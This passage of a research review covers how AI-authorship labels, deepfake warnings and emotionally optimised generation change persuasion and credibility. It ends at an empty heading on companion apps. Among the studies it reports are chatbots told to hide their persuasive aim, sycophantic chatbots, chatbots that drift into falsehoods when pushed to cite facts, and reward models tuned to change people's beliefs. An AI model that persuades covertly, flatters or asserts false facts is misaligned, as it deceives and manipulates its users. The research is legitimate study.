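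The effect could be larger when the AI label is compared with the human label. The AI label reduced the shift by an estimated 1.04 points, with an interval from a decrease of 2.89 to an increase of 0.80. A decrease of 2.89 points would be about 27 per cent of the shift seen with the human label. The estimated gap grew to 1.82 points when the researchers left out people who had not accepted their label. But this removed 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI group, so the remaining groups may have differed in other ways.

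Among participants above the median age, the AI label reduced the shift by a statistically significant 3.13 points compared with the human label. Compared with no label, which is the more relevant baseline for a labelling rule, the reduction was 1.36 points and could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that a labelling rule would make older readers harder to persuade.

The experiment also had no group that read an unrelated text. Some of the 9.74-point shift may have come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, especially as the survey reminded them of their first answer. If the messages shifted people's views by less than 9.74 points, a loss of 1.73 points would be a larger share of the messages' effect.

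Gallegos and colleagues chose little-known policies because people with weak opinions are easier to persuade, and a label can reduce a message's effect only if it has one. They also warn that labels may have unusually little effect on factual messages, since a statistic can persuade people regardless of who cites it. They expect labels to reduce persuasion more if AI produces more personal, human-sounding appeals. The label they tested also included the flattering word "expert", so a plain "AI-generated" notice might reduce persuasion more.

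### A newer model and a stronger notice

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a current model in live conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults exchanged two to six messages with a chatbot using GPT-5.6 Terra. It argued for one of 60 policies on which an earlier chatbot had been relatively persuasive. One group saw no notice. A second saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuading with facts, and an order to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

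| Notice | Average shift towards the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label plus purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The adjusted difference between the AI label and no label was 0.06 points, and the 90 per cent confidence interval makes it unlikely that the label removed more than about 16 per cent of the shift. However, 98 or 99 per cent of people in every group knew that they were talking to an AI chatbot, so the label gave them almost no new information. The experiment shows that a prominent reminder has little effect on people who already know, but it can't show how a label affects people who learn about the AI from it. A 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite, is more relevant to that question. It found that conversations with AI were about as persuasive when people believed that their partner was human.

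The notice with the chatbot's instructions worked much better, roughly halving the shift (*d* = 0.25). People who saw it reported about half a point more counterarguing on a seven-point scale and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. The researchers asked about counterarguing only after people had given their final opinion of the policy, so some may have reported more objections because the chatbot had failed to persuade them.

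It is also unclear which part of the notice mattered. The researchers had told everyone that the chatbot represented a campaign promoting the policy, so even people without a notice had reason to expect persuasion. The order to hide the chatbot's goal may have alarmed people more than the goal itself. Most companies would presumably leave such an order out of instructions they had to publish, so a real notice of this kind might have less effect.

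Warning people about a chatbot's behavior does not always protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that tended to flatter users and agree with them. A basic AI label did not measurably change what people thought of the chatbot. Explicit warnings about the flattery slightly lowered their trust in its morals (*d* = 0.16 to 0.18) and in its performance (*d* = 0.11), but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. The warnings also did not reliably reduce the feeling that the chatbot understood, validated and cared for them. People may be less inclined to resist a chatbot that supports them than one that argues for somebody else's policy.

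### Less credible, but less persuasive?

Credibility is how accurate or trustworthy people judge a message to be. It is easier to measure than persuasion because it takes only one question after the message. But a reader may doubt an article and still become more favourable to its proposal, or trust it completely and not change their mind.

In mid-2024, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt measured both credibility and policy support (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025). They showed 3,861 British adults, recruited through random sampling of addresses, an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of whether they work. The article looked like a BBC news page, and for about half of the readers it ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it.

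| Response | Change with the AI label | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy | −0.163 | 5 points |
| Interest in learning more | −0.096 | 4 points |
| Support for basic income | −0.022 | 5 points |
| Concern about online misinformation | −0.014 | 5 points |

Only the first two changes were statistically significant. Perceived accuracy fell by about the same amount whether the article promoted basic income or gave both sides, so readers did not seem to find AI authorship more suspicious in advocacy.

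Wang and colleagues suggest that labels may do little to reduce the persuasive effect of policy messages. Their experiment is weak evidence because they did not ask people about basic income before the article and had no control group that read nothing about it. If the article changed few minds, the label had little effect to reduce. The label also came at the end, after readers had taken in the case for the policy. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues is better evidence because it measured how much each person's opinion changed and showed the label first.

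The credibility penalty may have shrunk since 2024. Half of Wang's participants first read a short explanation of generative AI, and 53 per cent of them said they had heard at most a small amount about it or were unsure. The label's effect on perceived accuracy was 0.16 points smaller in this half of the sample, which implies a drop of roughly 0.08 points with the explanation and 0.24 without it. If a short explanation reduced the effect that much, two more years of using AI may have reduced it more.

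A label can also reduce credibility where it should not. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang showed 433 Chinese participants eight posts about food safety and disease prevention in the spring of 2024. GPT-4 wrote all eight in the style of the social network Weibo, four from accurate material and four from rumours that experts had debunked. Some posts carried a red notice that they had been "detected as being generated by AI".

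The label lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised that of false posts. The increase was about 0.7 points on the most likely reading of the published coefficients. The label therefore made it harder to tell good health information from bad, the opposite of what its supporters want. Among participants who disliked AI, the drop for true posts was larger, and the increase was smaller for false posts about food but not for those about disease.

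Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, so the label lends authority to false claims that sound factual, and that it also makes true explanations seem to lack human expertise. But the way they chose the posts suggests a simpler explanation, that the label just made readers less sure of their own judgement. In an earlier test, the true posts they selected had all scored above 3.5 for credibility, and the false ones had averaged between 1.5 and 2.5, so less certain readers would rate the true posts lower and the false posts higher. Testing false posts that sound convincing would help decide between these explanations. If the label raised their credibility too, that would support the idea that it lends authority, whereas a fall would suggest that it makes readers less certain.

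Lin and Zhang did not test whether anyone changed their mind about what to eat or how to avoid disease, so their result does not show that labels make false health claims more persuasive. Their result also rests on only four true and four false posts. *From AI labels to trust* calls for similar caution. It found that an AI label made AI-generated videos seem less authentic but did not directly change viewers' trust or willingness to share them. The drop in authenticity is unsurprising, since labeling a video as AI-generated is close to calling it artificial.

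### Videos that viewers know are fake

Knowing that AI made a message matters more when the message is supposed to be a recording of a real event. A filmed confession is evidence only if the person really confessed, whereas a statistic about college sports can be correct even if AI wrote it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether people disregard such videos once they know they are fake.

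In their second experiment, 275 Americans read about John Carter, a fictional local official, and watched what looked like secret footage of him in a bar. In most versions he admitted taking a bribe. Some viewers saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake of the same scene, in which software had replaced the actor's face. They then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty).

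| Video and warning | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, warning that this video is one | 0.62 |
| Real recording with noise covering the confession | −0.29 |

The specific warning removed about 60 per cent of the difference between the unwarned viewers and those who could not hear the confession. That share is uncertain because each group had only 34 to 48 people, but the remaining influence was statistically significant, and it persisted among viewers who said they believed the warning. In another experiment, with 175 people, warned viewers again rated Carter guiltier than the comparison group did (0.87 against −0.40, *d* = 0.96).

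The general warning worked about as well on the deepfake, but it also made people doubt real footage. When viewers watched the genuine recording of the confession, the warning lowered their average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.49. A public campaign about deepfakes could therefore help someone dismiss a real recording of their own misconduct.

Viewers may have kept believing in Carter's guilt because he was fictional. They knew nothing else about him, and some may have assumed that a story about a bribery video would be about a guilty man. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out this kind of explanation. Someone judging a real politician would have other information and might discount the video more, but might discount it less if they already disliked the politician.

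Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger experiment, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. They gave 1,250 British participants a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run accident that described the victim's injuries and her children's distress. Most participants then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness accused a politician of being the driver. Warned viewers were less convinced of the politician's guilt than unwarned viewers (*d* of about 0.76), but more convinced than people who had read only the briefing.

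These warnings reduced influence far more than the labels on policy messages did. They also gave viewers more information than an ordinary AI label would. Spearing and colleagues warned viewers that the video's content was "likely to be false", and Clark and Lewandowsky explained that deepfakes show people doing or saying things they never did. Viewers who see only a small "AI-generated" notice have to infer that the content may be false, and the same notice would be just as accurate on a harmless animation.

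### Stories that carry a message

Chu and Liu found in three preregistered experiments from 2024 that an AI label weakened stories' influence, according to Neuroscience News' *AI-Written Stories Rated Lower Due to Bias, Not Quality*. They took human-written stories from earlier research, had ChatGPT write its own versions from descriptions of the originals, and varied the labels on both. Readers who saw an AI label felt less transported into the story, counterargued more, and ended up with beliefs less in line with it. The label had this effect even though people don't usually read a story as a record of real events, so learning that AI wrote it does not disprove anything in it.

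Chu and Liu write in The Conversation that more than 2,000 people took part, and that half of the stories carried an AI label and half a human one. The experiments therefore compared the AI label with a human label and had no unlabelled group.

The stories' true origin had less consistent effects. Readers raised fewer objections to ChatGPT's versions than to the human ones in two of the experiments, and felt less absorbed by them in the other. The label, rather than the AI writing itself, thus appears to have made readers more resistant. In a separate experiment without labels, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (*I, ChatGPT*, 2025) found that 380 readers were less absorbed by stories from a 2023 version of ChatGPT than by students' stories. They linked the difference to ChatGPT's less frequent use of personal pronouns, which may not be true of newer models.

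The abstract of Chu and Liu's paper gives the direction of the label's effects but not their size. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) also gave people the same stories with different labels, and report in *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation* that the AI label lowered transportation by a *d* of 0.45 in one comparison and 0.44 in another. At that effect size, a randomly chosen reader who saw the human label would be more absorbed than one who saw the AI label about 62 per cent of the time. The effect was smaller for science fiction, perhaps because readers find it more fitting for a machine to write about the future.

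A drop of that size in absorption could still produce only a small change in belief. If losing one standard deviation of transportation lowered agreement with a story's message by 0.3 standard deviations (an invented figure), a label with a *d* of 0.45 for transportation would lower agreement by only about 0.14. The policy experiment could have missed a drop of roughly 0.1 standard deviations compared with the human label. The effects of labels on stories and arguments may therefore differ less than the contrast between a significant result and a null one suggests.

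### Do labels weaken stories more than arguments?

Labels could plausibly affect stories more than arguments, because a label may break a reader's absorption in a story, while someone reading an argument is probably already judging its claims.

The most direct support comes from *AI vs. Human Voices* (2024), which compared human and AI voices debunking myths about COVID-19 vaccination. The human voice influenced listeners' attitudes more, especially when the message was a narrative. Differences in how credible the speaker seemed did not explain why the advantage was larger for narratives. But the voices differed in sound as well as in whether the speaker was human or AI. An AI voice with flat delivery could weaken a story more than a list of facts, even if listeners thought the speaker was human.

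Comparing Chu and Liu's result with that of Gallegos and colleagues has limited value. Chu and Liu compared the AI label with a human label, and the policy experiment by Gallegos and colleagues is compatible with a loss of about a quarter of the messages' influence on that same comparison. The "expert" wording may also have limited any loss of influence from the AI label on the policy messages. The topics and the readers also differed. Todasco and Cesare did include a no-label group in their experiment on short fiction, but they measured enjoyment and other ratings, not whether readers' beliefs changed.

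To settle the question, researchers would need to present the same claim as a story and as a factual argument in the same experiment. They should also include an emotional appeal without a plot, such as a direct plea on behalf of a sick child. Otherwise, if an AI label weakened stories more than arguments, the cause could be the stories' emotion instead of their narrative form. Each version should appear with a plain AI label, a human label or no label, and people should rate their agreement before and after reading. Another group would read something unrelated, to show how much agreement changes without persuasion. Using several stories and several arguments would keep the result from depending on one weak piece of writing.

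The key result would be the difference between two label effects:

(shift from unlabelled story − shift from AI-labelled story) − (shift from unlabelled argument − shift from AI-labelled argument)

A positive number would mean that the label reduced the story's influence by more points. But if stories were more persuasive to begin with, the label could remove more points from them while removing the same percentage, so researchers should report both the point and percentage reductions.

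Such an experiment would have to be large. Gallegos and colleagues calculated that they needed about 500 people per label for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point effect. For a similar chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two label effects, an experiment would need about 1,000 people in each group. Comparing stories and arguments, each with and without an AI label, would therefore take about 4,000 people, and adding the human label or the emotional appeal would take more.

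## Explanations of the label effect

An AI label makes people respond much less favorably to a thank-you note, slightly lowers the ratings of a poem, and has no measurable effect on how far an argument about drug imports shifts opinion. Because a uniform dislike of AI would not produce this pattern, researchers have looked at what people conclude from the label, for example that nobody worked hard on the piece or meant it.

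### Effort and authenticity

People often judge quality by effort, which psychologists call the *effort heuristic*. If the label lowers ratings by making a work seem effortless, ratings should fall most where perceived effort falls most. Todasco and Cesare's experiment fits this explanation poorly, because the AI label drastically cut readers' estimates of the writing time but barely changed their enjoyment. A better test would vary effort directly, by telling some readers that a person wrote the story in six minutes. If effort explains the effect, those readers should like the story no better than readers who think AI wrote it.

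*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* favours authenticity as the explanation, because ratings of authenticity statistically accounted for the penalty in every experiment that measured them. But a story can seem inauthentic because its author never lived through anything like it, because nobody meant it, or because it seems copied, so authenticity may just be a name for several other explanations.

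It is also unclear how much human involvement would offset the label effect. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 American and British participants. An AI label made headlines seem less accurate even when they were true or a person had written them. Altay and Gilardi explain that people took the label to mean that AI had written the headlines entirely on its own. If so, mentioning a human contribution should help, but it made no difference with the prizewinning stories.

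### A missing mind

Psychologists distinguish two capacities people look for in a mind: *agency*, the ability to plan and act, and *experience*, the ability to feel. People tend to grant machines some agency but little experience. Messingschlager and Appel reasoned that this doubt about machines' ability to feel should matter most for contemporary fiction, which draws on everyday human life.

In one study, readers were less absorbed in contemporary stories, such as one about a couple's last goodbye, when the stories were attributed to AI. The label did not have this effect on science fiction. This fits the missing-mind explanation, since human authors haven't lived in the future either, but it also fits the simpler idea that AI seems a suitable author for science fiction.

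The sixteen experiments on creative writing count against the explanation that readers penalise work labelled as AI-written because AI has no inner life. If that were the reason, the penalty should be larger for first-person stories and for stories about people, but neither made a consistent difference. Reading an article about AI's emotional abilities did not shrink the penalty either, although the article had raised people's opinion of those abilities in a pre-test. But one article may be too little to change anyone's view of machine minds, and readers could accept that AI recognises emotions without believing that it has any.

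Intention may matter more in music than in fiction. Listeners in Wu and Holmes's study imagined fewer stories when they thought a program had composed the piece. A short story supplies the events whoever wrote it, but people listening to a piano piece have to invent them.

### Care

An author can have feelings without caring about the reader. Labeling a personal message as AI-written may weaken its effect by removing evidence that somebody cares. If so, the penalty should be large for messages meant to show concern and small for those meant to inform.

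This explanation has the best support. Attributing replies to AI hurt those that offered shared feeling or concern more than those that offered understanding, and using AI made letter-writers seem uncaring more than it made them seem incompetent. The strongest evidence is that labeling a message of blame as AI-written made its sender seem less cold. A general dislike of AI would have made the sender look worse.

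Mitrevska and colleagues describe another result that fits this explanation. Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and attributed them to AI or to the host. The AI attribution lowered trust only when people believed that some of the profiles were written by AI and others by hosts. Using AI reveals nothing about a particular host if every host does it, but if only some do, it may suggest that this host didn't want to make the effort. However, seeing a mixture also invites people to compare the profiles, which could lower trust even if they conclude nothing about the host's character.

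The absence of a person who cares about the audience cannot explain why people respond less favorably to a landscape painting labeled as AI-made, because people don't normally suppose that a painter was thinking of them. The label effect probably has different explanations for different kinds of content.

### A threat to human uniqueness

*Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people who believe artistic creativity sets humans apart mark AI art down because it threatens that belief. In four experiments with 1,708 people, participants found the same work less creative and less awe-inspiring when it was labeled as AI-made. According to PsyPost (2023), the whole difference in the third experiment came from people who strongly believed that creativity is uniquely human.

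That pattern does not require any threat, because someone who thinks only humans can be creative will conclude that a machine's painting is not creative even without feeling threatened. Asking people whether they feel threatened is a better test, and two experiments in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, with 909 and 908 people, did so. In both, perceived authenticity accounted for the lower ratings and feeling threatened did not. The main evidence for threat is still the heart data from Dunham and colleagues, which concentration could explain instead.

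### Recognising persuasion

Under the *persuasion knowledge model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994), people who notice that somebody is trying to influence them reinterpret the message in light of the tactic and may start to resist it. An AI label identifies the source of a message but not its aim, so under this model it should do little to reduce persuasion unless people take AI itself as a sign of manipulation.

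Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked people after the chat how strongly they thought someone had tried to persuade them. The AI label did not reliably change their ratings (−0.14 on a seven-point scale). The notice that also disclosed the chatbot's aim and instructions raised their ratings by 0.71 points compared with the AI label. People who saw this notice also thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Anger stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group, so people seem to have resisted by thinking critically rather than because they resented being pushed.

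The model therefore explains why labels on policy messages have so little effect. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) draws the same distinction, noting that disclosure can change how people see a message and its source without changing their response to the argument. But the model explains little about labels on art, since works such as still lifes do not usually contain an argument.

### Machines as experts

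The explanations so far concern how a label makes content less persuasive, but a label could also make it more persuasive, because people sometimes see machines as expert or neutral. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people welcome algorithmic advice in some domains, though they quickly abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. If seeing machines as expert or neutral matters here, labels should help factual content more than emotional content.

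The evidence is thin. *Sensed but Not Told* cites an experiment in which disclosing that AI had modified a news article slightly increased trust, but readers may have been rewarding the publisher's honesty. An AI label made Lin and Zhang's false health posts more credible, but either uncertainty or respect for machines could explain this. In the main policy experiment, the label described the AI as an "expert", so any benefit could have come from that word.

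### Two routes to a response

He and Sun combine several of these ideas in a *dual-process* account of music. Tempo, loudness, timbre and harmony affect feeling quickly and directly. Beliefs about the composer or performer shape a slower appraisal of the work's authenticity and the intention and effort behind it. A label doesn't change the sound, so it should change the appraisal more than the feeling. The same reasoning applies to pictures, with colour and composition in place of sound.

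Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, describe the related idea that people automatically respond to computers and fictional characters as if they were real social partners. Readers cry over characters who never existed, so they may still cry when they know that no human wrote the story.

Several results are consistent with the label working through deliberate thought. Attributing piano performances to AI lowered their likeability and perceived quality but barely reduced arousal. An AI label lowered ratings of paintings less when viewers also had to remember a number, a task that leaves less capacity for deliberation. In Agudo's study, listeners who learned that the artist was an AI lowered their opinion of the artist but not their rating of the emotion they had felt.

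Other results do not fit:

- Dunham's listeners reported weaker emotion under an AI label, and their heart data changed too.
- In Eiserbeck's experiment, the brain's early response to a smile largely disappeared when viewers believed AI had generated it.
- In three large experiments, readers reported a weaker emotional response to stories attributed to AI.
- Chia's listeners reported more positive emotion when pop songs carried an AI label.

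He and Sun allow the two routes to interact, which is realistic but makes the account hard to refute, because it can explain any result: the routes interacted if a label changes feeling and stayed separate if it doesn't. A stricter version would predict when the label takes effect, for example only after the first few seconds of listening. To test this, researchers would have to measure responses while the music plays instead of asking about them afterwards.

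### Reactions to AI in general

The largest body of evidence on reactions to AI comes from consumer research. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effects from 72 articles with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded less favourably to AI than to humans (*d* = −0.21).

| Kind of response | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| Affective | −0.31 |
| Behavioural | −0.22 |
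| Cognitive, such as judgements of competence | −0.11 |

The effect varies widely around the average. In a new study of this kind, the true effect would probably fall between −1.20 and 0.78 (the 95 per cent prediction interval), a range that extends from a severe penalty for AI to a substantial preference for it.

Feelings suffered more than judgements in the table, which seems to contradict the dual-process account. But most of these studies concerned AI advisers and services, not generated art or messages. About 80 per cent of the effects involved objective tasks, and only 18 per cent came from entertainment and lifestyle. An affective response in such a study is more likely to be unease about a robot or a recommendation than a failure to be moved by a song, and people can dislike dealing with an algorithm they consider competent.

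The penalty for AI was −0.27 when the alternative was a human expert and practically zero (0.01) when it was a non-expert. Much of the general aversion to AI may therefore be a preference for expertise. This preference cannot explain the penalty for creative writing, where the supposed human author was usually just a participant in an earlier study.

### Is the penalty fading?

Zehnle and colleagues also found that the penalty had shrunk.

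| Published | All responses | Affective | Behavioural | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.09 | −0.71 | −0.51 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.72 | – | −0.40 |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.60 | −0.32 | −0.31 |
| 2020 onwards | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.19 | 0.02 |

The row for the years before 2010 is based on only 14 effects, but the drop after 2019 is large. Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, from Valenzuela's business school, says resistance has fallen especially since 2022. The analysis can provide little evidence for this, because its latest articles date from 2023 and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022.

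Changes in what researchers study could produce such a trend without anyone changing their mind. Robots provoked a much stronger reaction (−0.83) than algorithms (−0.24), as did AI that performed worse than a human (−0.53) compared with AI that performed equally well (−0.23). If recent studies feature fewer robots and better systems, the average effect will shrink. Zehnle and colleagues also argue that effects are smaller in more realistic studies, but field settings, real incentives and measures of actual behaviour individually made no significant difference.

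If people really have changed, they may have grown used to AI, or younger generations may mind it less. De Rooij's *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* interprets the larger penalty among older people as a sign of a generational shift. Yet the average age of participants made no detectable difference in Zehnle's data, and the experiments on creative writing found no consistent difference by demographics or familiarity with AI tools. The age effect may be specific to visual art, or it may reflect which studies recruited older people.

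The distinction affects how fast the penalty would disappear. Familiarity could reduce it at every age within a few years, while a generational change would take decades. If people simply become less tolerant as they age, the average would not fall. To tell these apart, researchers would have to repeat the experiment, with the same works and labels, on people of the same ages in different years.

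The longest project on creative writing shows that a careless comparison of papers can give the misleading impression that readers have turned against AI. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) reported in March 2023 that disclosure had no meaningful effect. A later paper by the same researchers found a penalty that lasted until June 2024, but it includes an experiment from March 2023 that also shows a penalty when averaged across all its poems. Michigan Ross, Berg's business school, calls it an open question whether the penalty will persist, shrink or reverse.

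### Bias or reason?

Researchers often call the label penalty a bias. If readers cannot tell AI poems from human ones, and rate a poem lower only when they learn that AI wrote it, the label seems to distort their judgement. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) makes a similar argument, based on an experiment in which trained readers could not tell who had written the poems. It treats authorship as context that may change a poem's meaning, but that readers do not need in order to respond to the poem.

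Philosophers had a similar dispute about forgery long before generative AI. In his essay *Artistic Crimes* (1979), Denis Dutton imagined a listener who is thrilled by a pianist's speed on a recording, then learns that engineers sped up the tape. The sound is the same, but the listener had been admiring playing that never took place. Dutton argued that every work of art is a performance, the result of somebody solving problems with limited means, and that a forgery misrepresents what its maker achieved. On that view, authorship is part of what people appreciate, and someone who thinks less of a poem after learning that AI wrote it has corrected a mistake about the achievement.

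Alfred Lessing had argued the opposite in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965). He held that a forger may be dishonest and unoriginal, but that exposing the forgery does not make the picture less beautiful. Dutton's argument also leaves open how much human achievement an AI work contains. *Autonomy, Authenticity, Authorship and Intention in computer generated art* (2019) asks who the author of such a work is, what credit the developers deserve and how far the work depends on mimicking human art. A person who reworks AI output for weeks has achieved something, and readers who automatically mark that work down as much as fully machine-made work are not judging achievement very carefully.

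Whether the response is reasonable depends on what people are judging. Authorship is relevant to skill, effort and creativity, and de Rooij found the largest drop in judgements of that kind. Authorship is irrelevant to how bright a picture is, so rating a picture as less bright because of its label is a bias. So is hearing musical differences between identical recordings. Liking is harder to classify, because people may like a song partly for what somebody put into it.

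Dutton's defence does not extend to factual claims, because their accuracy does not depend on anyone's achievement. A reader who knows nothing else about a health post may reasonably trust it less if AI makes more mistakes than the usual source. Once the reader can check the evidence, there is no further reason to care who wrote the post.

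## Content generated to produce an emotional effect

Most of the label experiments used songs, stories and messages that nobody had adjusted to produce a particular emotion. Generated content can be optimised for emotional effect in four ways: someone can ask for a feeling in the prompt, a developer can train a model on what people approve of or engage with, a system can build a story around facts about one person, or it can change what it writes while monitoring that person's reactions. Monitoring lets the system adjust within seconds, whereas a plain prompt provides no feedback on how the audience responds.

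Emotional content seems to be good at holding attention. In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, however, it worked less well than facts.

### Prompting for a feeling

A model asked for a frightening or touching message relies on what it learned in training about how such writing looks. It receives no information about whether the message frightened or touched anyone. Audience reactions shape the message only if the person who wrote the prompt tests it on people and revises it.

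In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to add emotion to short fallacious arguments without changing the faulty reasoning. One argument was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them, and a model added an invitation to imagine the joy of watching them play. People who checked 200 of the rewritten arguments usually found them more emotional, but in 74 per cent of cases they did not recognise the emotion the researchers had requested. The checkers also often disagreed with each other, so some of these mismatches may only reflect how hard it is to name the emotion in a two-sentence argument.

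The added emotion made the flaws harder to spot. People were 5.5 per cent less accurate at judging whether an argument was fallacious, which would take someone from 60 per cent correct to about 57. Their score for naming the type of fallacy fell by 14.5 per cent. Yet they rated the emotional versions only slightly more convincing than the originals. Two of the three techniques in this part of the study also added a sentence, and extra text of any kind might distract people from a gap in the reasoning. Adding a neutral sentence to some of the arguments would have tested this.

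Readers found arguments more convincing when they perceived fear, sadness or enjoyment in them. That doesn't show that the emotion convinced them, because someone who already believes in a danger is more likely to find a warning about it frightening.

### Facts against feelings

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest comparison of persuasive strategies. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, chatbots argued for positions on political issues using one of eight randomly assigned strategies. Chatbots told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.34 points out of 100, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Chatbots told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.60 points.

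Storytelling and the other strategies all did worse than that. Two that work partly through feeling, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than even the basic instruction. Moral reframing ties an argument to the listener's own values. In deep canvassing, the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging them.

Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but the claims did not have to be true. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80 to 60 per cent when it was instructed to rely on facts. People can rarely check claims mid-conversation, so they may have been responding to how much evidence there appeared to be.

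This is a fair test of what chatbots do with a short instruction, but not of emotional appeals in general. A chatbot can produce more statistics in ten minutes than almost any human campaigner, but it may be mediocre at telling stories, especially if models often fail to produce the intended emotion. A charity that spent weeks refining one appeal might get a different result.

An experiment with voters that Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in December 2025 supports the same conclusion. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that, of 27 strategies, supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success, while the chatbots used emotional appeals less often and less persuasively. But the chatbots chose their strategies during the conversation, so emotional appeals would look weaker than they are if the chatbots used them mainly after facts had failed with a stubborn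 voter. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have made them warier of emotional anecdotes than of statistics. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites two further studies in which emotionally framed AI messages persuaded people less than logical ones.

Models also tend to appeal to logic when nobody asks them to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated everyday conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and compared the replies with 372 popular Reddit comments on the same questions. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9 per cent of the models' replies and 22.6 per cent of the human comments. The humans more often used negative emotion (by 10.3 percentage points) and testimony from non-experts. They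 also used social pressure, including threats, which never appeared in the models' replies.

The audit counted persuasive techniques but did not measure whether they changed anyone's mind. Its definition of a technique was so broad that nearly every AI reply contained one. The human comments were ones that other users had voted up, so they may be more emotional than typical advice. The models also did not rely on logic everywhere. They used more emotional language in conversations about mental health, where it might affect people most. In those conversations, 53.1 per cent of their replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6 per cent across all topics.

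### Training on approval

Training can lead a model to produce emotionally appealing replies even when nobody asks for them. In the usual method, people compare a model's replies and pick the ones they prefer. A second model, called a *reward model*, learns to predict these choices, and the developer then trains the first model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer warmth and agreement, the model becomes warmer and more agreeable. Because people judge individual replies, their choices can't reflect how months of such replies might affect someone.

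Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, argue that this process favours kitsch, meaning competent, conventional work that relies on stock emotions such as nostalgia or family love. They paired ten stories from a flash fiction competition with GPT-4o stories on the same themes and asked 101 people which story in each pair was kitschier, without saying who wrote them. People picked the AI story 59.5 per cent of the time. The figure was 85.1 per cent among those who took kitsch to mean emotionally charged writing, but 31.8 per cent among those who took it to mean bad art. Readers generally enjoyed the AI stories more.

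This fits the argument about training but does not confirm it, because the study did not include a version of the model from before its training on human preferences. The prompts may also have encouraged sentimentality. GPT-4o summarised each human story and then wrote a new one from the summary. One summary described a parent's "heartbreaking guilt and despair", which the original story had conveyed through a man drinking on a park bench.

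Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model that predicted how far each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive and led them to state more facts. A system that selects for belief change may therefore produce less emotional replies than one that selects for approval. Developers can also reward emotion directly. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a model whose reward combined persuasion, emotion, politeness, coherence and lack of repetition.

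### Predicted likes on YouTube

Emotional content may also be intended to increase engagement. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, collected about 227,000 videos and 2.8 million comments. Videos with moral or emotional appeals drew more likes per view, while those with logical arguments or appeals to authority drew fewer. The persuasion experiments found the reverse pattern. One reason may be that researchers pay participants to read an argument, whereas a YouTube video has to attract viewers' attention first. Another may be that viewers like videos that express what they already feel.

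The researchers then trained two versions of a small language model to write emotional comments. One learned from the 10 per cent of comments with the most likes and the other from a random selection. The first scored 7.25 predicted likes and the second 2.20. The prediction came from this formula:

predicted likes = total likes on the *K* most similar real comments / *K*

The two scores use *K* = 1, so each generated comment received the like count of the real comment it most resembled. No viewer saw the generated comments. The first model's score was unstable, falling to 4.88 with two similar comments and rising to 7.44 with five. Its comments resembled their nearest real ones less closely than the other model's did (0.79 against 0.89, where 1 is the maximum), which makes the like counts assigned to them less reliable. A real comment's likes also depend on how early it was posted and how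 many people watched the video.

Even a correct prediction would not show that a comment persuades people. People mostly like comments they agree with, so a comment denying climate change could collect thousands of likes without changing anyone's mind. The result suggests that training on popular comments produces text resembling popular comments. Such text could still help someone create a false impression of public opinion, but the study did not test this.

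### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

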